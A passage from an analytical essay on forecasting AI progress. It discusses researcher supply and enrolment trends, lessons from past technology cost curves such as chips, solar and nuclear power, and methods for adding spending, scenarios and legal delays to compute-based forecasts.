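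The Finnish and Italian results are compatible if the number of inventions depends on both how many graduates there are and where they work. Bianchi's modern example is the physicists and computer scientists who go into finance. AI laboratories now compete with banks for the same people and pay very well, so they can expand their research staff for some years even if the number of graduates does not grow. The banks, universities and other companies that lose these people are worse off.

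### Skills for putting inventions to use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that education matters most for spreading inventions. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have uses in most industries. Ding thinks the country that spreads a new technology of this kind most widely overtakes its rivals, whereas many scholars think the country that dominates the newest industries does so. Spreading the technology, in his view, requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists.

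Ding's main cases come from three industrial revolutions, and Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review them in detail in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Britain led the first with the help of a large class of mechanical engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. Germany had the best chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and further through the American economy.

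David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers a simpler explanation of the Japanese case. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy. He also blames Japanese governments for failing to reform the economy after 1990. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85% of the American level and its whole economy 71%. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but they don't show that a lack of computing skills was what held it back.

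Ding also admits that he cannot specify exactly which kinds of training work, since they changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. Forecasters therefore can't use his theory to calculate how fast a country will adopt AI from the state of its universities, but it is more useful for predicting which countries will gain most. It implies a long delay between an invention and its effect on productivity, which supports those who expect AI to affect the economy slowly. People may need less training to use AI than earlier technologies because they can give it instructions in ordinary language. But companies still need staff who can reorganise work around it and recognise its mistakes.

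### From enrolment to the laboratory

Enrolment in US computer science programmes is falling. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) reports that undergraduate numbers in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, they fell by 18% and graduate numbers by 27%. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights Series* shows that graduate numbers had already fallen 14% in autumn 2025, which implies a further fall of about 15% in 2026. Some of these students may have switched to related subjects. National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* describes rapid growth in data science and data analytics, which had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025.

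The number of foreign graduate students in the United States also fell 5.9% in autumn 2025, after years of steady growth (National Student Clearinghouse, *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges*, 2026). In spring 2026 it was about 148,000, down 4.3% from a year before, and at public four-year universities it was down 9.2% (National Student Clearinghouse, *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends*). These figures cover every subject, so they are only an indirect sign of how many foreign AI researchers will later work in the United States. Ding considers it self-destructive for the United States to turn away Chinese students, because they add to its supply of AI engineers.

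These changes will take years to affect laboratories. A student who starts a computing degree in autumn 2026 will usually graduate in 2030, and one who goes on to a doctorate will finish in the mid-2030s. The full effect on invention takes longer still. In *Does education lead to more innovation?*, Toivanen and Väänänen show that the number of Finnish patents closely tracked the number of new engineering students 30 years earlier, though they concede that their choice of dates can be criticized. *Parental Education and Invention*, which uses data on 1.45 million Finns, reports that a parent's master's degree makes a child more likely to invent. Immigration rules can affect supply faster. A ban on hiring foreign researchers would take effect within months, although those already in the country might stay.

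The earlier example shows how much this timing matters. With the weights Whitfill and colleagues used, 1% more research staff eventually raises effective compute by about 0.64%. If staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, that accounts for 0.13 of the 1.13 OOMs of yearly progress. The table shows the wait if staff numbers stop growing now or in four years, when today's new students would start work.

| Research staff | Milestone 4 OOMs away | Milestone 8 OOMs away |
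|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.6-fold a year throughout | 3.5 years | 7.1 years |
| Stops growing now | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| Stops growing in four years | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

In this model, a shortage of researchers that begins in 2030 delays a 2034 milestone by about five months and cannot affect one in 2028. This estimate harshly assumes that the number of researchers stops growing, whereas a 27% fall in graduate enrolment would only slow that growth. Permanently losing a quarter of the existing staff would cause a delay of less than a month. However, the model treats all researchers as equal, and losing a few exceptional people could slow a laboratory by much more than their share of the staff suggests.

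Universities could not train researchers fast enough to supply the yearly doubling of research labour in Kwa's forecast. Laboratories can keep up that pace for a while because they employ only a small share of the world's programmers and scientists and can hire from the rest. Kwa assumes 10% yearly growth after 2029, which is closer to the rate that chip research sustained for more than four decades.

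### AI as a replacement for researchers

AI that writes code and runs experiments can make up for some of the missing people. Suppose researchers spend a share $c$ of their time on work that AI speeds up by a factor of $u$, and the rest on work it does not speed up at all. Each researcher then gets through

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/u}$$

times as much work as before. If coding takes 60% of the time (a number chosen for illustration) and AI doubles its speed, which is the AI Futures forecaster's guess for today, researchers do 1.43 times as much. A laboratory with 30% fewer researchers would therefore get as much done as it did without AI. If AI made coding six times as fast, researchers would do twice as much work, and if coding took no time at all, 2.5 times as much.

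The limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. If AI could also set up experiments, run them and analyse the results, $c$ might reach 90%, and the limit would be ten. Research would then depend on the remaining tenth, which is mainly research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The AI Futures Project models this skill separately. Compute would also become scarcer, because AI researchers who propose ten times as many experiments need more chips to run them.

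A fall in enrolment could do the most harm to the supply of research taste. People seem to learn research taste mainly by doing research under somebody who already has it, often starting with the routine work that AI now does. If laboratories hire fewer beginners, they save money at once but may have fewer experienced researchers in the 2030s. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it would not matter if AI learned research taste before the shortage arrived.

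Education matters to forecasts of AI capability mostly in scenarios where progress is slow. Even if the Automated Coder doesn't arrive until mid-2032, a student who started university in 2026 will usually not have finished a doctorate. If AI can do most research by then, a shortage of graduates will have little effect on later progress. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that people will still be doing most of the research in 2034 could add about five months to the timeline in those scenarios and leave the others unchanged.

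## What past technologies show

Engineers and economists have extrapolated trends in cost and performance for decades, so earlier technologies offer a test of how well forecasts work without a theory of customers, wages or law. Most of these trends track what a product costs rather than what it can do, but like compute trends, they depended on somebody continuing to pay for the progress.

### Time against experience

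Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 products, from transistors to beer, and compared several formulas for predicting costs. The simplest is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

$$c_t = B\,e^{-mt}.$$

Its main rival is the experience curve, or Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplanes. Cost depends on $x_t$, the total number of units produced so far, and falls by a fixed share each time that total doubles:

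$$c_t = B\,x_t^{-w}.$$

A forecaster who extends a trend line by date is using the first formula, and so assumes that costs would keep falling even if nobody bought the product, which the second formula rules out.

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They took a past year, fitted each formula to the data available by then, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came close. The reason is that production of most of the 62 products grew at a roughly constant rate. If cumulative production grows at the rate $g$, then $x_t$ is itself an exponential function of time, and the two formulas give identical forecasts whenever

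$$w = \frac{m}{g}.$$

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose a product's cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts its cost by 20%. After ten years it costs 33% of its original cost, and both laws fit perfectly. If growth then slows so that a doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts that over the next ten years the cost will fall to 57% of its level at the slowdown, while Moore's law still predicts 33%.

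The test therefore supports trend extrapolation mainly for periods of steady production growth. Nagy and colleagues point out that production rarely fell much in their data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, got similar results with 51 products, but their hindcasts assumed that future production was known, whereas anyone using Wright's law in practice must also forecast demand. Lafond and colleagues conclude that a time trend forecasts just as well under business as usual, while an experience curve can show what a change in policy would do, provided that experience actually causes costs to fall.

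### American war production

That proviso matters because cheaper products also attract more buyers. The economist William Nordhaus showed how badly this can mislead. Let costs fall at a rate $a$ for reasons unrelated to production, let demand grow at a rate $d$ for its own reasons, and let a 1% price cut raise sales by $\epsilon$%. If experience has no effect on costs at all, a researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will still find a slope of

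$$\beta = \frac{-a}{a\epsilon + d}.$$

With $a$ and $d$ both at 5% a year and $\epsilon$ at 1.5, the slope is −0.4, so costs would seem to fall by 24% with every doubling of production. A government might then subsidise the product to bring its cost down, although the extra production would not lower it.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied a period in which demand did not depend on price. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what the war required and cut their orders as the war changed, so production did not follow a smooth exponential curve. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour needed for each car kept falling.

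The study used three sets of records. The table shows how much cost fell with each doubling of cumulative production and what share of the average fall came from time alone.

| Records | Number of series | Fall per doubling of production | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

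The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time mattered roughly equally. This estimate is rough because the effect of experience in the contract prices disappears if each branch has its own time trend, and because Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending, which also grew fast during the war. The effect of time includes discoveries that other industries paid for, so that part of the progress was not free.

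If AI hardware behaved like the average wartime product, its cost would fall about a quarter more slowly if production grew half as fast. A forecaster who ignored demand would not expect this slowdown, while one who attributed the entire fall in cost to demand would expect a slowdown twice as large.

### Chips

Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, made the best-known technical extrapolation in 1965. According to his own account, quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he plotted the number of components on the most complex circuits, which had reached 50 or 60, saw that it had doubled every year, and extended the line for another decade to about 65,000. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. Continuing the yearly doubling from 1975 to 1985 would have overestimated the number of components by a factor of 32.

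The line doesn't show who was buying the chips. Private firms were sceptical at first, and IBM, the semiconductor companies' biggest private customer, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 computers. In *Anteing Up*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Slomovic (1988) attributes the circuits' move into large-scale production to two government decisions. NASA announced in 1962 that it would use the circuits in the prototype guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force chose them soon afterwards for its Minuteman II missile.

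| Year | Integrated circuits sold (millions of dollars) | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

The early shares are estimates. The trade article *Integrated Circuit Industry* (Electronics World, 1965) put the military's share of 1964 sales at about 65%, but the government was the main customer on either figure. The high prices it paid justified the first factories, and its large orders gave manufacturers the practice they needed to cut costs. Government research money seems to have mattered less than the orders. Texas Instruments developed the first working circuit without government funding, though with military customers in mind, and a study that Slomovic quotes found that almost none of the major semiconductor inventions came directly from defence projects. Robert Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit,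 gave the government more credit. His *Integrated circuits in military equipment* traced about $100 million of research spending back to an initial $2 million of public money.

From 1965 to 1968 government chip purchases doubled, while other customers' purchases rose ninefold. A forecaster who extended the technical trend through those years would have been right, because commercial buyers arrived as government orders became less important. But the military lost influence over what the industry made. By 1979 it was struggling to get leading-edge chips that suited its needs, and it started a special programme that eventually cost about $1 billion.

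Computer makers became the chief customers, and cheaper computers in turn helped engineers design better chips. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains the long fall in costs with a simple identity:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of good silicon}} \times \frac{\text{silicon area}}{\text{transistor}}.$$

Each new generation of manufacturing technology roughly halved the area of a transistor. Processing cost per area stayed almost constant over long periods because manufacturers periodically moved to larger silicon wafers. With a new generation every three years, the cost of a transistor fell by 21% a year. In the 1990s the industry began publishing joint roadmaps so that the suppliers of lenses, materials and factory equipment would be ready at the same time, and the forecast became a plan that companies worked to meet. New generations then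 arrived every two years, which implies a fall of 29% a year.

The two-year cycle ended in 2014, and Intel's next generation took about five years. At that pace, the cost per transistor would fall by only 13% a year if each generation still halved transistor area and processing costs held steady. But processing costs were no longer steady, because the industry never made its planned move to an even larger wafer. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* dates the levelling-off in the cost per transistor to the three-dimensional transistors of 2011, which designers adopted because they had run out of room on the flat surface.

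Decades of steady progress had also hidden an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers needed for each doubling of chip density. The steady trend shows only that the industry spent enough each year to sustain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling costs 30% more than the last and the industry begins by spending 10% of its revenue on research. If revenue grows by 40% per doubling, research takes a shrinking share of it and the trend can continue. If revenue grows by only 10%, research takes 53% of revenue after ten doublings. A chart of chip density would look the same in both cases until the industry could no longer pay for the next doubling. A forecaster can tell the two cases apart by comparing the cost of each doubling with the industry's revenue.

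### Solar cells

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a 2,330-fold fall after adjusting for inflation. The price of coal, by contrast, has shown no long-term trend for 150 years. Since 1980 the price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year, so extrapolating that trend would have worked well. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies in which both experts and formulas tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

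In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) explained the fall in solar panel costs by modelling the cost of a panel from its physical ingredients and the size of the factory, using data for three years.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
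| Typical factory output (megawatts a year) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

A panel that converts more sunlight produces more watts from the same materials. The improvement in efficiency from 8% to 15.2% would by itself have cut the cost per watt by 47%, and it accounts for almost a quarter of the total fall in the model, which also includes the other improvements. Larger factories also cut costs such as labour and electricity. In the model, these costs per wafer vary with factory output $K$ as $K^{-0.27}$, so they fell by about a third between 1980 and 2001 and by nearly two thirds between 2001 and 2012.

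Kavlak and colleagues conclude that public and private research was the most important cause over the whole period, with economies of scale nearly as important after 2001. Governments paid for much of both. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, found that government and university programmes produced 10 of the 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency. Almost all of the twenty most important improvements came in the ten years from the mid-1970s, when the United States spent over a billion dollars on solar research. Most of them came from university and government researchers, who had no large factories to learn from, so an experience curve explains that period poorly.

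Later, governments subsidised the buyers instead. Gregory Nemet, quoted by the trade site I-Connect007, says policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China created a market that let manufacturers automate and expand. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) models competition between panel makers and argues that studies of these subsidies reach wrong conclusions if they ignore the innovation the subsidies induced.

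Solar module costs fell by about 9% a year from 1980 to 2001 and 11% a year from 2001 to 2012. Someone who extended the first trend in 2001 would have made a good forecast without knowing that German electricity customers were about to subsidize solar power, but could not have predicted what would happen if the subsidies stopped. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, but the importance of factory size after 2001 suggests that costs would have fallen considerably more slowly in a small market.

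### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but the actual number was about 100. Engineers were right that reactors would work, but the plants became much more expensive, and utilities stopped ordering them. According to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of electricity from new American reactors generally doubled or tripled, and for several decades expert forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

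Reactor orders stopped partly because demand for electricity slowed. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, a rate that doubles it in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to between 2 and 3%. A utility that started a ten-year project in 1972 would have planned for 97% more demand and got about 28% more, so it needed less than a third of the capacity it had planned to add. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made things worse for the industry, but orders had already collapsed.

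Regulation also changed while nuclear plants were under construction. Builders had to redesign and sometimes redo finished work, and they paid interest on their loans during the delays. Economists disagree about how much of the rise in costs the rules caused. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. Indirect costs are hard to separate from the effects of regulation, because stricter rules can create a need for more supervisors and inspections.

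*Apples to Apples to Atoms*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, attributes part of nuclear power's poor cost record to the variety of reactor designs. Its data show costs falling with experience in several countries for a single type, gas-cooled reactors. Another version of the article, Greentech Media's *The Problem With Comparing Learning Rates Across Energy Technologies*, adds that costs fell consistently in South Korea. Critics objected that the institute's data leave out interest during construction, which makes up much of the cost of delays. The South Korean case is still evidence that rising costs were not inevitable.

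The causes also reinforced each other, which is another reason nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Weak demand meant fewer orders and little chance to build the same design repeatedly, so costs stayed high. High costs and long delays then deterred the remaining customers. A forecast that extended only the technical progress of the 1960s would have been badly wrong, whichever cause mattered most.

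### British industrialisation

A forecaster in 1760 who looked only at past productivity in cotton spinning would have predicted very little change, because there was no trend to extend. Britain mechanised spinning later that century. A common estimate is that an Indian hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and that British machines needed about 300 hours of labour in 1795.

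In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen used relative prices to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that used capital and coal to save labour paid off there before they did elsewhere. His best-known example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one worker spin several threads at once. He calculated that buying one would have earned a return of about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and a negative return in India. On this argument, inventors in France had no reason to spend years developing it.

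Ugo Gragnolati, Daniele Moschella and Emanuele Pugliese challenged Allen's calculation in 2011. He had assumed that a spinner with a jenny would produce the same amount of yarn in less time. If the jenny triples hourly output, a spinner who used to work 100 days saves 67 days of labour. But a spinner who keeps working 100 days produces as much yarn as 300 days of hand spinning, a gain of 200 days. The benefit is three times as large, and on that assumption the jenny would have been profitable in France as well. Allen replied that it was still much more profitable in England.

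Other critics doubted that labour was expensive for British employers. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argued that British workers were better fed and more skilled than French ones, so employers who paid higher wages also got more work done. They later found that English industry grew fastest in areas with low wages and many skilled mechanics. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2019) collected records of hand spinners' earnings and found that pay was low and had not risen much before the machines arrived. Allen disputed their reading of the evidence, and they defended it in a reply. The dispute over spinners' pay is not settled, and it matters a great deal for Allen's account of the jenny.

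Allen's case about coal is easier to defend. Early steam engines used so much fuel that they made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. By Allen's figures, engineers cut the coal needed for a given amount of work from about 45 pounds to 2 over the following century and a half, which made the engines worth using in countries where coal was expensive. Cheap fuel gave the early, wasteful engines a market, much as NASA did for early chips. Modern studies of wages and patents support Allen's general mechanism, though they cannot show what English spinners earned in 1760. Prices and skills may help forecasters explain why a trend starts, which extrapolation cannot do.

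### Which cases get into the record

Chips, solar cells, nuclear power and the British cotton industry are a poor sample because they are famous cases. The statistical databases have a different bias. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, because they wanted to study improvement. Nuclear power was among the 13 they dropped, along with crude oil, petrol, maize and gas pipelines. Their method estimates how well a forecaster can predict the costs of a technology already known to improve. It doesn't estimate how likely a promising technology is to keep improving, which readers of AI forecasts want to know.

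Some of the 13 had records too short or erratic to prove a trend, so they are not all failures. The cost of Brazilian ethanol, for instance, fell by about 5% a year, but with large swings. Nagy and colleagues did not choose technologies because they had improved, but they needed at least ten years of continuous data on both cost and production. This excluded products that disappeared within a few years or that nobody thought worth measuring. Farmer and Lafond included trends that broke partway through, and found such breaks too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

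Popular histories favor dramatic cases. A writer can argue that trends continue by choosing chips and solar panels, or that they break by choosing nuclear power or supersonic airliners. A fairer test would follow every technology that was growing fast in some past year, such as 1970. Without a full list of those technologies, a count of successes and failures cannot be used to estimate the probability that the AI trend will last. The cases are more useful for showing what can happen when customers or rules change.

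### How AI compares

The early buyers of chips did not need to make a profit from them, and solar subsidies often had the force of law. Much of the money for AI's expansion comes from investors, who expect a return and can withdraw more quickly. AI spending also has less room to grow because it is already large. The market for integrated circuits was worth $4 million in 1962, while the largest technology companies are investing about $777 billion this year, mostly in data centres. If that sum doubled every year, it would pass $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of world output. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power in the 1970s, when companies committed large sums years before they knew what demand would be. Data centres take much less time to build than reactors did, though, so their owners can correct mistakes sooner.

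AI is also moving much faster than the earlier technologies. The number of components on a chip takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold if it doubles every two years, while training compute takes less than five years at its growth rate since 2010. The chip industry had most of the 1960s to replace its military customers with commercial ones, but AI companies may have to find new sources of revenue every year or two to keep training compute growing at this rate.

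The short record adds to the uncertainty. In Farmer and Lafond's basic model, costs follow a steady trend with a random shock each year, and these shocks accumulate. If $K$ is the typical size of a shock, a forecast made $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ years of data has a typical error of

$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

For a ten-year forecast, that is 4.0 times $K$ with 16 years of data, about the length of the training compute record, and 5.5 times $K$ with five years. Sales of AI chips have grown at their current rate for less than three years.

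AI's main advantage over nuclear power is that it has more uses. A reactor makes one product, electricity, which utilities could also get from coal. *Engines of Power* (2021), which compares AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, describes how factories reorganised their work around electric motors and could then expand into mass production. A technology with many uses can lose one group of customers and find another, as chips did. AI already has customers in many industries, but licensing, liability and other rules that slow its use will partly determine whether those customers can replace programming as a source of growth.

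AI also differs from the other cases in that its progress depends on an older trend, falling computing costs, that has itself weakened. Flamm expected these costs to fall much more slowly than in the past and thought software might become the main source of improvement. Since then, AI has given chip makers a new reason to advance. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a commentary by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, argues that buyers of AI chips accept higher manufacturing costs because the finished systems earn enough to cover them. If so, AI companies now have the role that the Air Force and NASA had in the 1960s. A fall in AI spending would then reduce the number of chips that laboratories buy and also weaken the incentive to develop the next generation, so two of the growth rates in a compute forecast, spending and calculations per dollar, would probably slow together.

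## Adding the missing drivers to a forecast

A forecast that leaves out customers, investors or lawmakers may still be right about how far away a milestone is and how fast hardware improves. A reader can keep those parts and add the missing driver. Forecasters have four main ways to do this, ranging from rewriting the equations to asking people a better question.

### Let revenue set the spending

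The most direct method replaces an assumed spending trend with a rule that spending follows sales. The earlier version of this rule kept software growth fixed. If software growth follows compute, the rule becomes more sensitive.

Suppose software efficiency grows $\sigma$ times as fast as physical compute, counted in OOMs. In the example of a milestone 4 OOMs away, $\sigma$ is 0.73. Suppose also that revenue rises by $\beta$% for each 1% of extra effective compute, and that a laboratory spends a fixed share of its revenue on training. Then spending grows at

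$$g_M = \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,g_H, \qquad \kappa = \beta(1+\sigma).$$

If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies revenue by 2.1, spending grows 1.5-fold a year. It grows 3.2-fold if the multiple is 2.8, and fivefold if the multiple is 3.0. Nobody can measure the multiple well enough to tell 2.8 from 3.0. Above about 3.8, $\kappa$ passes one and the equation gives no steady growth rate, because each round of spending earns more than enough to pay for a larger one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treating AI progress as a set of feedback loops, each with a strength equal to the product of the elasticities along it.

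Revenue growth in 2026 implies a multiple above 3.8, so a usable rule needs a ceiling:

$$M_{t+1} = \min\left(k\,R_{t+1},\; s\,M_t\right).$$

Here $R$ is revenue, $k$ is how many dollars investors let a laboratory spend for each dollar it earns, and $s$ is the fastest growth the chip supply allows. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year, which suggests an $s$ of about 1.7 once the leading laboratories can no longer take chips from other users. If that limit takes effect after three years of 3.2-fold growth, the wait in the example rises from 3.5 years to 3.9. If it takes effect after two years, the wait rises to 4.7.

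Whitfill and colleagues took a simpler route and replaced the compute trend with OpenAI's spending projections. They also published a web tool that converts any path of compute or dollars into a path for METR's time horizon. Using it takes a few minutes, but the result depends on the accuracy of the spending path, and a company's projections may be optimistic.

*GATE* is the most ambitious version, since its planner chooses all the investment. Epoch AI warns that this can give the results a "substantial upward bias", because the planner counts benefits of research that no real company could collect. Optional settings that make the planner invest less help reduce this bias, but the user has to guess their values. To make the planner uncertain about automation, for example, the user must choose how many possible futures to include and how far automation gets in each.

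### Weight several scenarios

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single rule can write down several spending paths and give each a probability. The AI Futures Project does something similar with methods in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, where each forecaster chose weights for the three ways of locating the Automated Coder milestone. They gave the most weight to coding uplift. They have a clearer idea of how much uplift corresponds to the milestone than of how much revenue does.

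Weights can also account for a single effect that a model leaves out. Brendan, one of the forecasters, noted that the project's model omits AI's contribution to hardware research, which would make a very long final stage unlikely. Brendan therefore capped the time each simulation could take to get from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts. The cap was two, five or ten years, or no limit, with equal chances. A quarter of the simulations also had a minimum of six months, to allow for steps that can't be sped up. This adjustment took little work and let readers see the guess behind it.

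Scenarios can also leave out possibilities. In the baseline of Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026), yearly investment in AI chips, data centres and power grows from $765 billion in 2026 to $1,636 billion in 2031, or 16% a year. If training budgets grew only that fast and software progress slowed in proportion, the wait in the example would be about 11 years. This is more a stress test than a forecast, because laboratories can grow faster than the industry for a few years, but 16% is well below the slowest growth in the scenarios, which is 1.5-fold a year.

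### Add a yearly chance of legal delay

The AI Futures Project's forecasters decided that dates assuming no slowdown are more informative than dates that try to account for the chance of one. A forecast of what will actually happen has to include that chance. To add a legal delay, a forecaster needs only estimates of its probability, length and severity. In each simulated year, the forecaster draws at random whether a delay begins and, if one does, reduces progress for its duration.

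A forecast can include a yearly probability that governments halt AI development. This is easy to program and works with almost any model, but the probability is hard to estimate because there are almost no past halts to estimate it from. Two careful people could reasonably choose 3% and 15% a year.

### Ask for conditional estimates

Forecasters can also give separate answers for each state of the world, which shows where they disagree. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their sample included 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

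Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They stressed to participants that the scenarios described what AI could do and that regulation or habit might delay its use. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the American economy both overall and within each scenario.

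| Economists' answers | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Median forecast of yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The economists thought AI would probably advance a lot but growth would hardly change. Their most common explanation was that new technologies take a long time to spread. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5%, compared with 5.3% for the AI specialists. The economists also expected labour force participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 in that scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. A shorter account, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), adds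 that the respondents who expected the most growth tended to cite scientific breakthroughs made by AI.

Because the economists forecast growth separately for three AI scenarios, readers can substitute their own probabilities. Weighting the three forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast, though medians don't always average out this way. A reader who gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance, and splits the rest in the same proportions as the economists, gets 2.8%, a small increase given how much that reader disagrees with them about AI.

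Karger and colleagues also broke down the total variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 79% came from each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario. Disagreement over how much growth a given scenario would bring accounted for 16%, and disagreement over which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%. By contrast, Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that experts disagreed mainly about the AI itself.

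Three limits of the study could affect this result. Respondents who chose "rapid" may have imagined quite different AI systems, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may have been disagreement about AI. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have moved forecasts closer to past values. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey.

The survey covers how AI would change the economy, but checking a compute forecast requires estimating how changes in the economy or the law would affect AI. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of an Automated Coder by 2031 if the five largest buyers of AI chips spend less in 2028 than in 2027, the chance if their spending does not fall, and the probability that it will fall. If these are 30%, 60% and 20%, the overall chance is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60%, or 54%, so a forecaster who had said 65% should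 revise at least one of the four estimates. Karger and colleagues ran similar checks and asked people to reconsider answers that were inconsistent.

Such answers don't measure cause and effect. If spending fell because AI had disappointed, the low chance of an Automated Coder would reflect that disappointment as well as the missing chips. The method also takes a lot of people's time, although one forecaster can use it alone.

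### A worked forecast

A forecast can combine spending scenarios with a possible legal delay using simple arithmetic. In the example of a milestone 4 OOMs away, hardware still improves 1.4-fold a year and software growth moves in proportion to compute. The milestone is then 2.7 years away if spending grows fivefold a year, 3.5 years if it grows 3.2-fold and 7.2 years if it grows 1.5-fold. In this illustration, the paths have weights of 25%, 45% and 30%, and there is a 25% chance of a legal delay that stops all progress for one year. The weights and the chance of delay are not based on data.

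| Spending growth | Wait without delay | Probability | Wait with delay | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.7 years | 18.75% | 3.7 years | 6.25% |
| 3.2× | 3.5 years | 33.75% | 4.5 years | 11.25% |
| 1.5× | 7.2 years | 22.5% | 8.2 years | 7.5% |

The median is the earliest date at which the cumulative probability passes half. The 2.7-year and 3.5-year outcomes together have a probability of 52.5%, so the median is 3.5 years, the same as in the original forecast. But the mean is 4.7 years, and 30% of the probability lies beyond 7 years, so adding the missing drivers changes the risk of being badly wrong.

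A more pessimistic forecaster might choose weights of 15%, 30% and 55%.

| | Weights 25/45/30 | Weights 15/30/55 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 years | 7.2 years |
| Mean | 4.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 70% | 45% |
| Chance of more than 7 years | 30% | 55% |

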